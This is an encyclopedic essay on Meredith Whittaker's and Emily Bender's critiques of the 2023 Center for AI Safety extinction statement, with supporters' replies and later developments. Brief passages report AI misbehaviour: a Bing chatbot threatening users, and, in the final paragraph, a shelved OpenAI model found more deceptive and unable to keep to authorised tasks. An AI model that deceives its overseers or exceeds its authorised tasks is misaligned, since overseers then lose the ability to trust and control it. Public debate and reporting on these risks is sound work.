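# Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender's 2023 critiques of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement

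## The one-sentence statement and its two critics

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, formally the Statement on AI Risk, on 30 May 2023. Its full text is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Several hundred people signed it, including the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

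Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had both spent years criticising the AI industry. They responded that the warning served the industry and drew attention away from harm the industry was already doing. The debate has grown since. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the public increasingly hears such warnings as a safety alarm, and that US senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.

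Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The term covers more than the CAIS statement, which mentions only extinction, because it includes a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Present harms are damage that people have already done with AI systems. Examples include surveillance, police arresting the wrong person because of a faulty face match, agencies using biased software to decide who gets a loan or a benefit, and companies taking writing and pictures without consent or underpaying the workers who label their data. Many people call the researchers who study present harms the "AI ethics" community and those who study catastrophic risks the "AI safety" community, though Bender disputes that division.

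### The spring of 2023

Another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a much longer open letter on 22 March, before the CAIS statement. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and also called for new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Few of the signatories came from the leading laboratories.

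Then, in early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google. His work on neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, had earned him the nickname "godfather of AI", and he now said that part of him regretted that work. He told the New York Times that he could not see how to keep bad actors from misusing the technology, according to Fortune (2023). He called Google a "proper steward" and, CNN reported, had left so that he could speak freely about the risks.

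Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he suggested that the government might license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and guessed that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman then talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a professor testifying alongside him, said that unemployment was surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not told the senators what was. Altman replied that the industry could do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".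 He did not use the word "extinction" in that answer, though it appeared in the statement he signed two weeks later.

In London on 24 May, Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the bloc if it could not, as Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. He objected to the draft's "high risk" category, which might have covered models like GPT-4 and subjected them to extra safety requirements. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable. By 26 May Altman had tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave, which DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called a U-turn.

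A person can consistently want licences for the most powerful future models and object to how a particular law treats current ones. Still, the European regulation Altman resisted was a draft close to becoming law, while what he had welcomed in Washington was an idea. People inclined to doubt AI executives' sincerity therefore had a new reason to do so four days before the extinction statement appeared.

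### Why one sentence

The idea of a single sentence came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought it would draw broader agreement than a longer letter. He had been trying to raise the subject of human extinction from AI for a decade. For most of that time, he later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, researchers treated it as taboo and feared for their careers if they mentioned it. In *Facing ai extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist that April, Krueger (2023) recounted how the White House press secretary failed to keep a straight face when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone.

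The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) placed a short preface above its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In it, CAIS acknowledged that people were already discussing a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but said that the most severe ones remained hard to talk about. CAIS intended the statement to open up that discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took severe risks seriously. In the technical sense, a belief is common knowledge in a group when each member holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know. A researcher who privately worries about extinction but believes that colleagues would scoff has a reason to keep quiet, and a public list of colleagues who share the worry removes some of that reason.

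Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, similarly told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also complained of a misconception that there were only a handful of "doomers" in AI. Altman's evasive answer in the Senate is reasonably consistent with this account, but also with a less flattering one.

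The statement works more as a record of agreement than as an argument, since it doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction or estimate how likely that is. Hendrycks defended its brevity by saying that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and that every added detail would have given somebody a reason not to sign. The pause letter had already drawn an objection of this kind. Meyer (2023) pointed out in a Fortune article, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that Altman had faulted that letter for lacking "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. This objection didn't apply to the CAIS statement, which didn't call for a pause.

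The statement's brevity left it vague. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it did not say what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them, or who should do it. Meyer concluded that this lack of detail had probably attracted the executives, since they could sign without committing to anything and the sentence made their products seem more powerful. A statement designed to avoid objections to its remedies will also suit signatories who want no remedies, and readers cannot identify those signatories from the list of names.

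Later campaigners called for specific policies. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, also very short, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) wishes the world had listened in 2023 and goes further than the 2025 statement, calling for a global shutdown of advanced AI development.

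### Who signed

CAIS first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the large laboratories, where some employees signed it. CAIS says it verified signatories by email or personal contact. Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers at publication, and over 100 signatories were professors of AI.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and did not sign. No other leader at Meta signed either, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out. The academics who signed included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Several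 signatories taught at Chinese universities. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

The signatories from industry included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and senior people from Microsoft and Google. One of the Google signatories, Marian Rogers Croak, ran the company's centre for responsible AI, so people who study present harms and people who worry about extinction are not entirely separate groups.

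A third group, with no professional stake in AI, included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the singer Grimes. Meyer asked another member, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, why he would risk drawing attention away from climate change. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

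Most readers heard about a narrower group of signatories. The New York Times headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders", DW's attributed it to "top AI executives", and Fortune's put Altman's name first. CAIS had headed its own press release "Top AI Scientists Warn". The difference matters to the dispute that followed, because an objection about commercial motive applies fully to Altman and hardly at all to McKibben or Kane. But the industry's involvement was real and newsworthy. Executives of the companies building the technology had signed a warning about it, and DW noted that many of the less famous signatories also worked at companies such as Google and Microsoft.

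### The two critics

Whittaker spent 13 years at Google, one of those companies. In a TIME profile, she dates the current wave of AI hype to about 2013 rather than to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. At that time she controlled a research budget, and someone asked her to fund a machine-learning system to predict genocides. She wanted to know how the system would define genocide and what data it would use to recognize one. After reading more about the field, she concluded that this kind of AI depended on amounts of data and computing power that only the richest technology companies had, and that they had amassed these through what she calls the surveillance business model. In her view, the word "intelligence" is largely a new label for that older business, and it helps the same companies enter any market they choose.

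While still at Google, Whittaker helped organise staff protests against Project Maven, a contract under which the company was developing machine vision for the US military's drone programme. Google did not renew the contract. She also helped organise the mass walkout over the company's handling of sexual harassment. She had co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. According to her account, as recorded by the institute, managers told her that to stay at Google she would have to "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her role at the institute. She left in 2019 and accused the company of retaliation, which Google denied.

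Whittaker later became senior advisor on AI to Lina Khan, chair of the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator. Her advice covered the link between corporate concentration and harm from AI. In 2022 she became president of Signal, a messaging service that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. By the time of the extinction statement, she had confronted an AI company as an employee and helped a government think about regulating the industry.

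Bender came to her critique through academic work in linguistics, and TIME's profile of her notes that she does not consider herself an AI researcher. Her central claim is that a system can produce fluent text without understanding any of it. A 2020 paper she co-wrote illustrates this with a thought experiment in which two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable while an octopus listens in. The octopus eventually learns to predict each person's replies so well that it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The deception fails when the other islander needs help fending off a bear, because the octopus has learned only patterns of words and knows nothing about bears.

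The following year Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmitchell", published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model that strings words together according to how they tend to occur in its training text, without reference to meaning. The dangers they saw in the models of the day were the energy the models consumed, the prejudices the models absorbed from text nobody had properly examined, and people's readiness to take fluent output for the work of a mind. Bender has also pressed researchers to state which languages their systems were built on, a practice colleagues now call the "Bender rule", because results in English may not carry over to other languages.

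The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as its first reference, to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. This was a strange use of the paper, which denied that such models understood anything. Bender responded to the extinction statement within hours. By early afternoon on 30 May, Meyer had quoted her tweet telling people to worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, and not about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

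## What Whittaker and Bender argued

Whittaker and Bender both thought the extinction statement deserved suspicion, but for different reasons, and a reader could accept either argument and reject the other. Whittaker focused mainly on power, arguing that a few companies control AI and that the people who run them could stop developing it if they wanted to. Bender mainly criticized AI hype, meaning claims that exaggerate what AI systems can do.

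### Whittaker on power

Whittaker had made much of her case before the statement existed. In early May 2023, just after Hinton left Google, she gave Fast Company an interview, published as *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. Hinton had told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, Bender's co-author on the Stochastic Parrots paper, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker called this "stunning". She argued that present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure work, and she could not see how anyone could say those harms weren't existential. She heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me", coming from a millionaire with investments in AI startups whose position only a superintelligent machine could threaten.

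Whittaker uses "existential" differently from the people she is criticising. They mean threatening the existence of humanity. A wrongful arrest doesn't do that, though it may ruin the person arrested. She seems to understand their standard but reject it, because it gives little weight to the harms that other people suffer. This is a fair challenge to put to Hinton, but it doesn't show that the larger danger is imaginary, and extinction would also kill the people Whittaker is defending.

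Whittaker also complained that she did not see Hinton at the rallies or hear him object when she and others were organising inside Google and the company pushed back. Hinton had said that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving. Whittaker answered that it might be easier but was not more effective, because employees who stay can collectively refuse to do the work.

The same idea underlies her argument that executives who could stop AI development themselves are not acting in good faith when they ask others to act. She made it in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, published the week of the statement. She said the public would know the warning wasn't "just theater" when it saw the signatories quit their jobs, "unplug the data centers" and actually stop development. She compared them to a US president who puts out a statement asking someone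 to please issue an executive order.

The comparison fits only the signatories who run laboratories, such as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and even for them it is inexact. Only a president can issue an executive order, but if Altman switched off OpenAI's systems, Google's could keep running. The professors who signed had no data centres to shut down. Hinton had already quit his job, which had not impressed Whittaker.

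Whittaker argued that executives signed a statement they didn't mean because talk of extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms (the distraction claim). In the same article she listed lost jobs, copyright infringement and privacy violations as matters the signatories would rather not discuss, and pointed to a large body of research on such harms. Mark Sullivan, who wrote the article, thought this might explain why Altman had welcomed regulation in Washington but resisted the European Union's.

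Whittaker told The Atlantic that someone was using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needed to solve, a remark quoted in fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025). In her May interview, she had described how children telling ghost stories work one another up until the story becomes hard to disbelieve, and she thought people fell into a similar "trance" when a chatbot seemed to listen to them. Her argument therefore doesn't require every signatory to be lying, since some could be frightened while others make use of that fear.

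All of this assumes that the story is false. Whittaker told Will Heaven, in an interview for MIT Technology Review, that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950, and that the belief was closer to "an article of faith" than to science. Low (2023) reposted Heaven's article as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*.

On 5 June Whittaker spoke at re:publica, a digital-society festival in Berlin. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, reported that she presented AI as a continuation of the technology companies' long assault on people's rights. Her examples included underpaid data labellers, art taken without permission, and software that scans people's phones to get round encrypted messaging, an obvious concern for her as president of Signal. She said there was no evidence that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence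 "or ever will be". When Meyer asked her afterwards whether she saw any good uses for current AI, she replied that one could float "a billion hypotheticals", but that none would come about unless the companies' incentives changed. Meyer found this too dismissive, but it is consistent with Whittaker's scepticism about hypothetical catastrophes.

### Bender on hype

In *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, published by Vice's technology section, Motherboard, Bender said the statement looked like "a media stunt". She thought it served to make the technology seem "way more powerful and effective than it is" and to draw attention away from harm that people were already doing with it. She listed polluted information, bias repeated at scale, exploited workers, surveillance such as the "digital border wall", and stolen data and creative work. She explained the timing by saying that European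 regulators were "not falling for the AI hype", so companies whose business depended on such practices would naturally want to change the subject.

Her posts that day, including the one about Skynet, made the same point with cartoons and films. In another, which Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she wrote that when "AI bros" scream about a monster to distract everyone, people should do as Scooby-Doo does and pull off the mask. In a typical *Scooby-Doo* episode, the monster turns out to be a local businessman scaring people away from a crime. The joke summarizes her argument, which depends on the threat being fake.

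In July, Bender argued in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023) that AI ethics and AI safety were not two halves of a once-unified field that had split.

A month later, in an essay with Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, Bender explained more fully what separates the two groups. *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype* argued that "AI doomers" cite "junk science" from corporate laboratories instead of research on harm. One example was a 155-page Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Another was OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data, which outsiders could not check because OpenAI would not disclose the data. Bender and Hanna also objected that many tests of AI lack construct validity, meaning that the tests do not measure what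 they are supposed to.

According to the hype argument, companies publish inflated results, people worried about extinction treat those results as evidence, and politicians then spend their time on imaginary machines. Bender and Hanna compare a language model to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question, and argue that people supply the meaning themselves.

Scientific American first published the essay in August 2023 and printed a revised version in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". The online text now follows the revision. Most changes are small, but the revision omits the August version's call for policymakers to consider both AI's harm to the climate and the unregulated accumulation of data and computing power.

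Both versions describe the extinction statement loosely. Bender and Hanna write that "hundreds of industry leaders" co-signed it, which leaves out the many professors and the signatories from outside the field. They also write that CAIS asserted the risk was "akin" to nuclear war and pandemics. CAIS did group the three as "societal-scale risks", but it compared them only as priorities, without claiming that they are equally likely or work in similar ways. Vice made a bigger error by telling readers that the signatories thought AI was as likely as pandemics or nuclear war to cause extinction. These slips do not affect what Bender and Hanna say about present harms.

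### The shared argument

Put together, the two critics' case runs roughly like this:

1. People are already using AI systems in ways that harm others, especially those with little power. This is factual and well documented.
2. There is no scientific evidence that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. This is a factual claim about the evidence, though people disagree about what would count as evidence.
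3. A few companies control the most powerful systems, and their executives could stop building them. This is factual, with the limit that each executive can stop only one company.
4. Those executives benefit from warnings about extinction, which make their products seem powerful and point regulators towards future systems. This is factual and disputed.
5. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited, so concern about extinction uses up some of what present harms need. This is the distraction claim, also factual and disputed.
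6. Governments should deal with harms that people are suffering now before harms that may never happen. This is a value judgement.

Therefore, governments should not make extinction from AI a global priority.

Whittaker relies most on the third premise and Bender on the second, but both need the second to reach the conclusion. A company can profit from a true warning. If Altman sincerely believed that his product might kill everyone and kept building it, that would be a reason for more alarm about extinction. The good-faith objection is therefore a much better argument that the public shouldn't trust executives to write the rules than that there is nothing to regulate.

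How someone judges the sixth premise also depends on their view of the second. Most people would put a real injury ahead of an imaginary one. But someone who thinks extinction has a one in ten chance of happening does not regard the danger as imaginary, and disagrees with Bender mostly about probability.

The second premise is also hard to settle. Karina Vold, a University of Toronto philosopher who signed the statement, had conceded in a 2017 paper quoted by Heaven that arguments for an unprecedented event "must be theoretical in nature". She and Whittaker roughly agree on how little direct evidence there was, but Whittaker concluded that the fear was a kind of religion, while Vold concluded that it deserved attention anyway.

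### Other critics

Several researchers objected to the statement on the day or soon after, and some conceded more than Bender did. Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, was close to her. Luccioni told Motherboard that the statement was a "misdirection" from questions of consent, legality and false information, and that it misled people by putting a "very hypothetical" danger on a level with pandemics and climate change, which were already hurting millions. (CAIS had not mentioned climate change.)

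Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, asked why something has to be an "existential risk" to matter. Her objection doesn't depend on whether the risk is real. She was puzzled that people preferred "saving the world" to helping the next person.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the most careful of these objections in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity, but denied that this made the risk a global priority, because a priority has to be urgent as well as important. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If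 the danger is further off and depends on some unpredictable scientific advance, as they thought most signatories believed, more urgent risks should come first.

The first half of this resembles the good-faith objection, but the three authors were willing to keep discussing extreme risks as long as those risks did not dominate the conversation. They expected a "rogue human" using AI to do serious damage long before a rogue AI could. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building godlike systems at all. A signatory could accept much of this. The dilemma omits a middle case, in which the danger is some years away but preparing for it takes just as long.

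### What the critics say now

Whittaker's recent warnings are mostly about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat* (Nolan, 2025) reported her view that agents threaten the existence of secure messaging, and that consumers and businesses were unprepared for the risks to security and privacy. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) reported her saying in June 2026 that chatbots "are not your friends" and that agents like Microsoft's Copilot amounted to a backdoor into private data. *Мередіт Віттакер* (Сизов, 2026), a longer account in Ukrainian, includes her reply to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who predicted that people could leave all their Christmas shopping to Copilot. She argued that the agent would need her credit card,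 browser, calendar, home address and access to her Signal messages to learn what everyone wants and then buy it. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but it is little help once an agent on one of them can read the message.

Signal has an interest in Whittaker's warning about agents, much as OpenAI had an interest in its own warning. That is no reason to think she is wrong, and the same standard should apply to the people she criticises.

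Whittaker still dismissed the extinction risk in October 2026, when she told the BBC that fears of AI turning on humanity had no scientific basis and that the real danger was careless use. The interview appeared in Portuguese as Mohan's *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (2026) and in Serbian as the BBC's *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (2026), where she attributes the horror stories to excited boys.

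Bender and Hanna expanded their essay into a book, *The AI Con*, in May 2025. The book distinguishes between motives more carefully than Bender's 2023 posts did. It accepts that some signatories of public statements on AI risk are genuinely worried, but says that others, including Altman and Musk, are "running" a con to attract investment. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes Bender and Hanna's summary, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", along with their claim that nearly all "doomers" consider AI development a net good. This fits Altman but not Krueger, who had the idea for the statement and now wants to shut advanced AI development down. Bender and Hanna's advice to readers includes refusing to use AI products and laughing at the companies' claims, which Bender told GeekWire they call "ridicule as praxis".

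Bender has since focused more on the language of the debate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to face matching, protein folding, chess programs and chatbots. If so, a warning about extinction "from AI" does not identify a source of danger. She and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen also object to words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) suggest asking what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". They think that describing software as an agent hides the people who build and use it, who should answer for its output.

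Bender repeated the distraction claim to the BBC in spring 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called AI companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that diverts people's attention from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

In May 2026, Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to a panel on existential risk that Bernie Sanders had hosted, with Krueger among the speakers. In the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they were dismayed that Sanders, known for defending workers, now put extinction first. Krueger had told Sanders that the danger came from autonomous agents, not chatbots. Bender replied that an agent was still a text generator that somebody had connected to other software so that it took "random actions"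 in the world. Hanna added that Krueger was excusing the people who make those connections. When he said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, Hanna called it "bullshit" and asked for evidence. Krueger was closer to the truth, as AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Krueger also said that he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years. Bender joked that she would be surprised too, because she thinks it is "never gonna happen". Her prediction is much stronger than the claim that nobody has evidence for superintelligence, and a reader could accept everything she says about present harms without sharing her confidence.

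## How supporters replied, and whether the warning served industry

Supporters of the extinction statement rarely answered Whittaker or Bender by name. They mostly answered the distraction claim in general terms, and a few also answered the charge that AI companies were using the warning to promote themselves. More than three years of company behaviour now provide evidence about that charge.

### "Yes/and"

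Hendrycks responded to the distraction claim on the day the statement came out. TechCrunch reported him as saying that societies can manage several risks at once, so "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He called systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization important and urgent too. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he added that it would be reckless to address only present harms, and also reckless to ignore them. The same article quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at Hanna's institute, calling the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

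The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had expected the objection. In the press release it issued with the statement, it said it was crucial to address the harm people were already feeling from AI. Hendrycks gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks.

His two short lists include some of the harms Bender raised, such as bias and polluted information. They omit the three harms Whittaker had named, which were lost jobs, copyright infringement and privacy violations, as well as the underpayment of workers who label data. Most of the missing items are things companies do on purpose when they build and sell AI. The lists may omit them only because they are short, but Whittaker would have predicted this gap.

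Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had volunteered to help word the statement and collect signatures, gave a fuller answer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, 2023). They wrote that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. They described a health system's algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending to estimate need, and discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had historically spent less on them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. In their examples, Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to save effort and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

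Brauner and Chan therefore proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social impact as remedies for both problems. Bender and Hanna's essay of the same month also asked policymakers to look at the accumulation of data and computing power, so the two camps agreed on more than their tone suggests. The common-cause argument is weaker when a system does harm while working as intended, as when a company copies an artist's work without paying. Brauner and Chan conceded that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

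Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, told Fast Company that he signed because the statement sounded true whether the problem was more or less under control or AI would kill everyone by default. "That's a tent large enough to include me," he wrote. The same article included Whittaker's demand that signatories unplug the data centres, but he was explaining his signature, not replying to her. Her criticism would not have fitted him well anyway, since in March 2023 he had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, and had called in TIME for governments to shut down all large training runs.

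### A low bar for large losses

Whittaker claimed that there was no evidence for existential risk. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that how much evidence we should need depends on how much there is to lose. He was replying to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which he chose partly so that he could criticise an institution rather than named individuals. The editors had made a similar case to Whittaker and Bender's, writing that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened arguments for regulation.

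Price's principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. One way to formalize this is to assume people will tolerate an expected loss of at most T. A danger that would cause a loss of L then deserves attention whenever its probability is above T/L, a threshold that falls as L grows. Emergency rooms already apply this principle when they accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse.

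Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned against launching, but NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit. Even that may not be strict enough, since a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths.

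Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has run trials that would give a probability for AI catastrophe. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large trials either, and that people who must decide have to work with expert judgement. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

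This only helps if the experts deserve trust, and Bender and Whittaker think many of them don't. The principle also sets a bar for taking a danger seriously, and the bar for making it a global priority is higher. Lazar and his co-authors could accept everything Price says and still argue that other risks are more urgent. But the principle does count heavily against dismissing the subject, as Whittaker did when she called the belief an article of faith.

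Price treats attacks on a messenger's motives as irrelevant, except where motive affects credibility. This is a useful test for the signatories. Stuart Russell, whose expertise Price cites, passes it, but Altman, whose company stood to gain, does not. The AI case also differs from Thiokol, where managers overruled the engineers' warning, because some AI company leaders signed the warning themselves and then kept developing the technology.

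### Who started the warning, and who gained

An academic proposed the warning's format, a non-profit organised it, and well-known researchers saw the sentence before the companies did, so the claim that industry invented it is wrong. Brauner and Chan say that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. The Center for AI Safety's list also includes people with no AI company to promote, such as Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Christine Parthemore, who runs a centre on strategic weapons. A few outsiders did have money at stake. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had invested in the company.

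If fear of extinction were good for technology companies in general, their chiefs would presumably spread it, but most played it down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, although Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the statement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

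This is good evidence against a Big Tech conspiracy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Apple had other products to sell in 2023, whereas a young laboratory had to persuade investors that its technology would change the world. Warning that the technology might cause human extinction helps to persuade them.

California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, is a better test of the laboratories. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans to prevent catastrophic harm, and to be able to shut those models down. A sister organisation of CAIS co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

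OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which counts against the theory that they warned of extinction to get rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford. But their opposition strengthens the good-faith objection, because supporting regulation takes little commitment while it remains hypothetical. Altman had asked Congress for licences while resisting the European Union's draft, and OpenAI then opposed a state bill about the dangers he had described.

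Altman's statements over time fit more than one explanation. In June 2015, as he was co-founding OpenAI, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He had no chatbot to advertise then, so he may well have meant it. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. If he had been using fear as advertising, he had no obvious reason to stop as his company grew, unless the fear had begun to attract regulators.

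Companies can gain from a warning whatever their reasons for giving it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at Bender's university, thought a focus on existential harm might give OpenAI and Google cover to keep racing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that frightening stories may be the best advertising a company can get. It discusses GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's training and failures. OpenAI published the card voluntarily and left the human testers' prompts and interventions out of one alarming story, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others later repeated. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the executives were bluffing, but told Popular Science that most of them meant well.

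The sums involved have since grown. As Anthropic made its stock-market debut in November 2026, Bender was again urging regulators to examine harms to workers, the environment, education and healthcare, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). It is hard to say how much of an AI company's value comes from warnings about its products, because the warnings also give investors a reason to stay away.

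Bender and Hanna still tend to group people who merely gave the warning with people who gained from it. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticize leading Democrats for growing closer to the tech industry and "AI safety" grifters. Some safety advocates do work closely with the companies, but it is hard to see what OpenAI would gain from Krueger's call for a shutdown.

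### Whittaker's test in 2026

Whittaker had said she would believe the executives when they stopped developing AI. OpenAI took a small step in that direction in September 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

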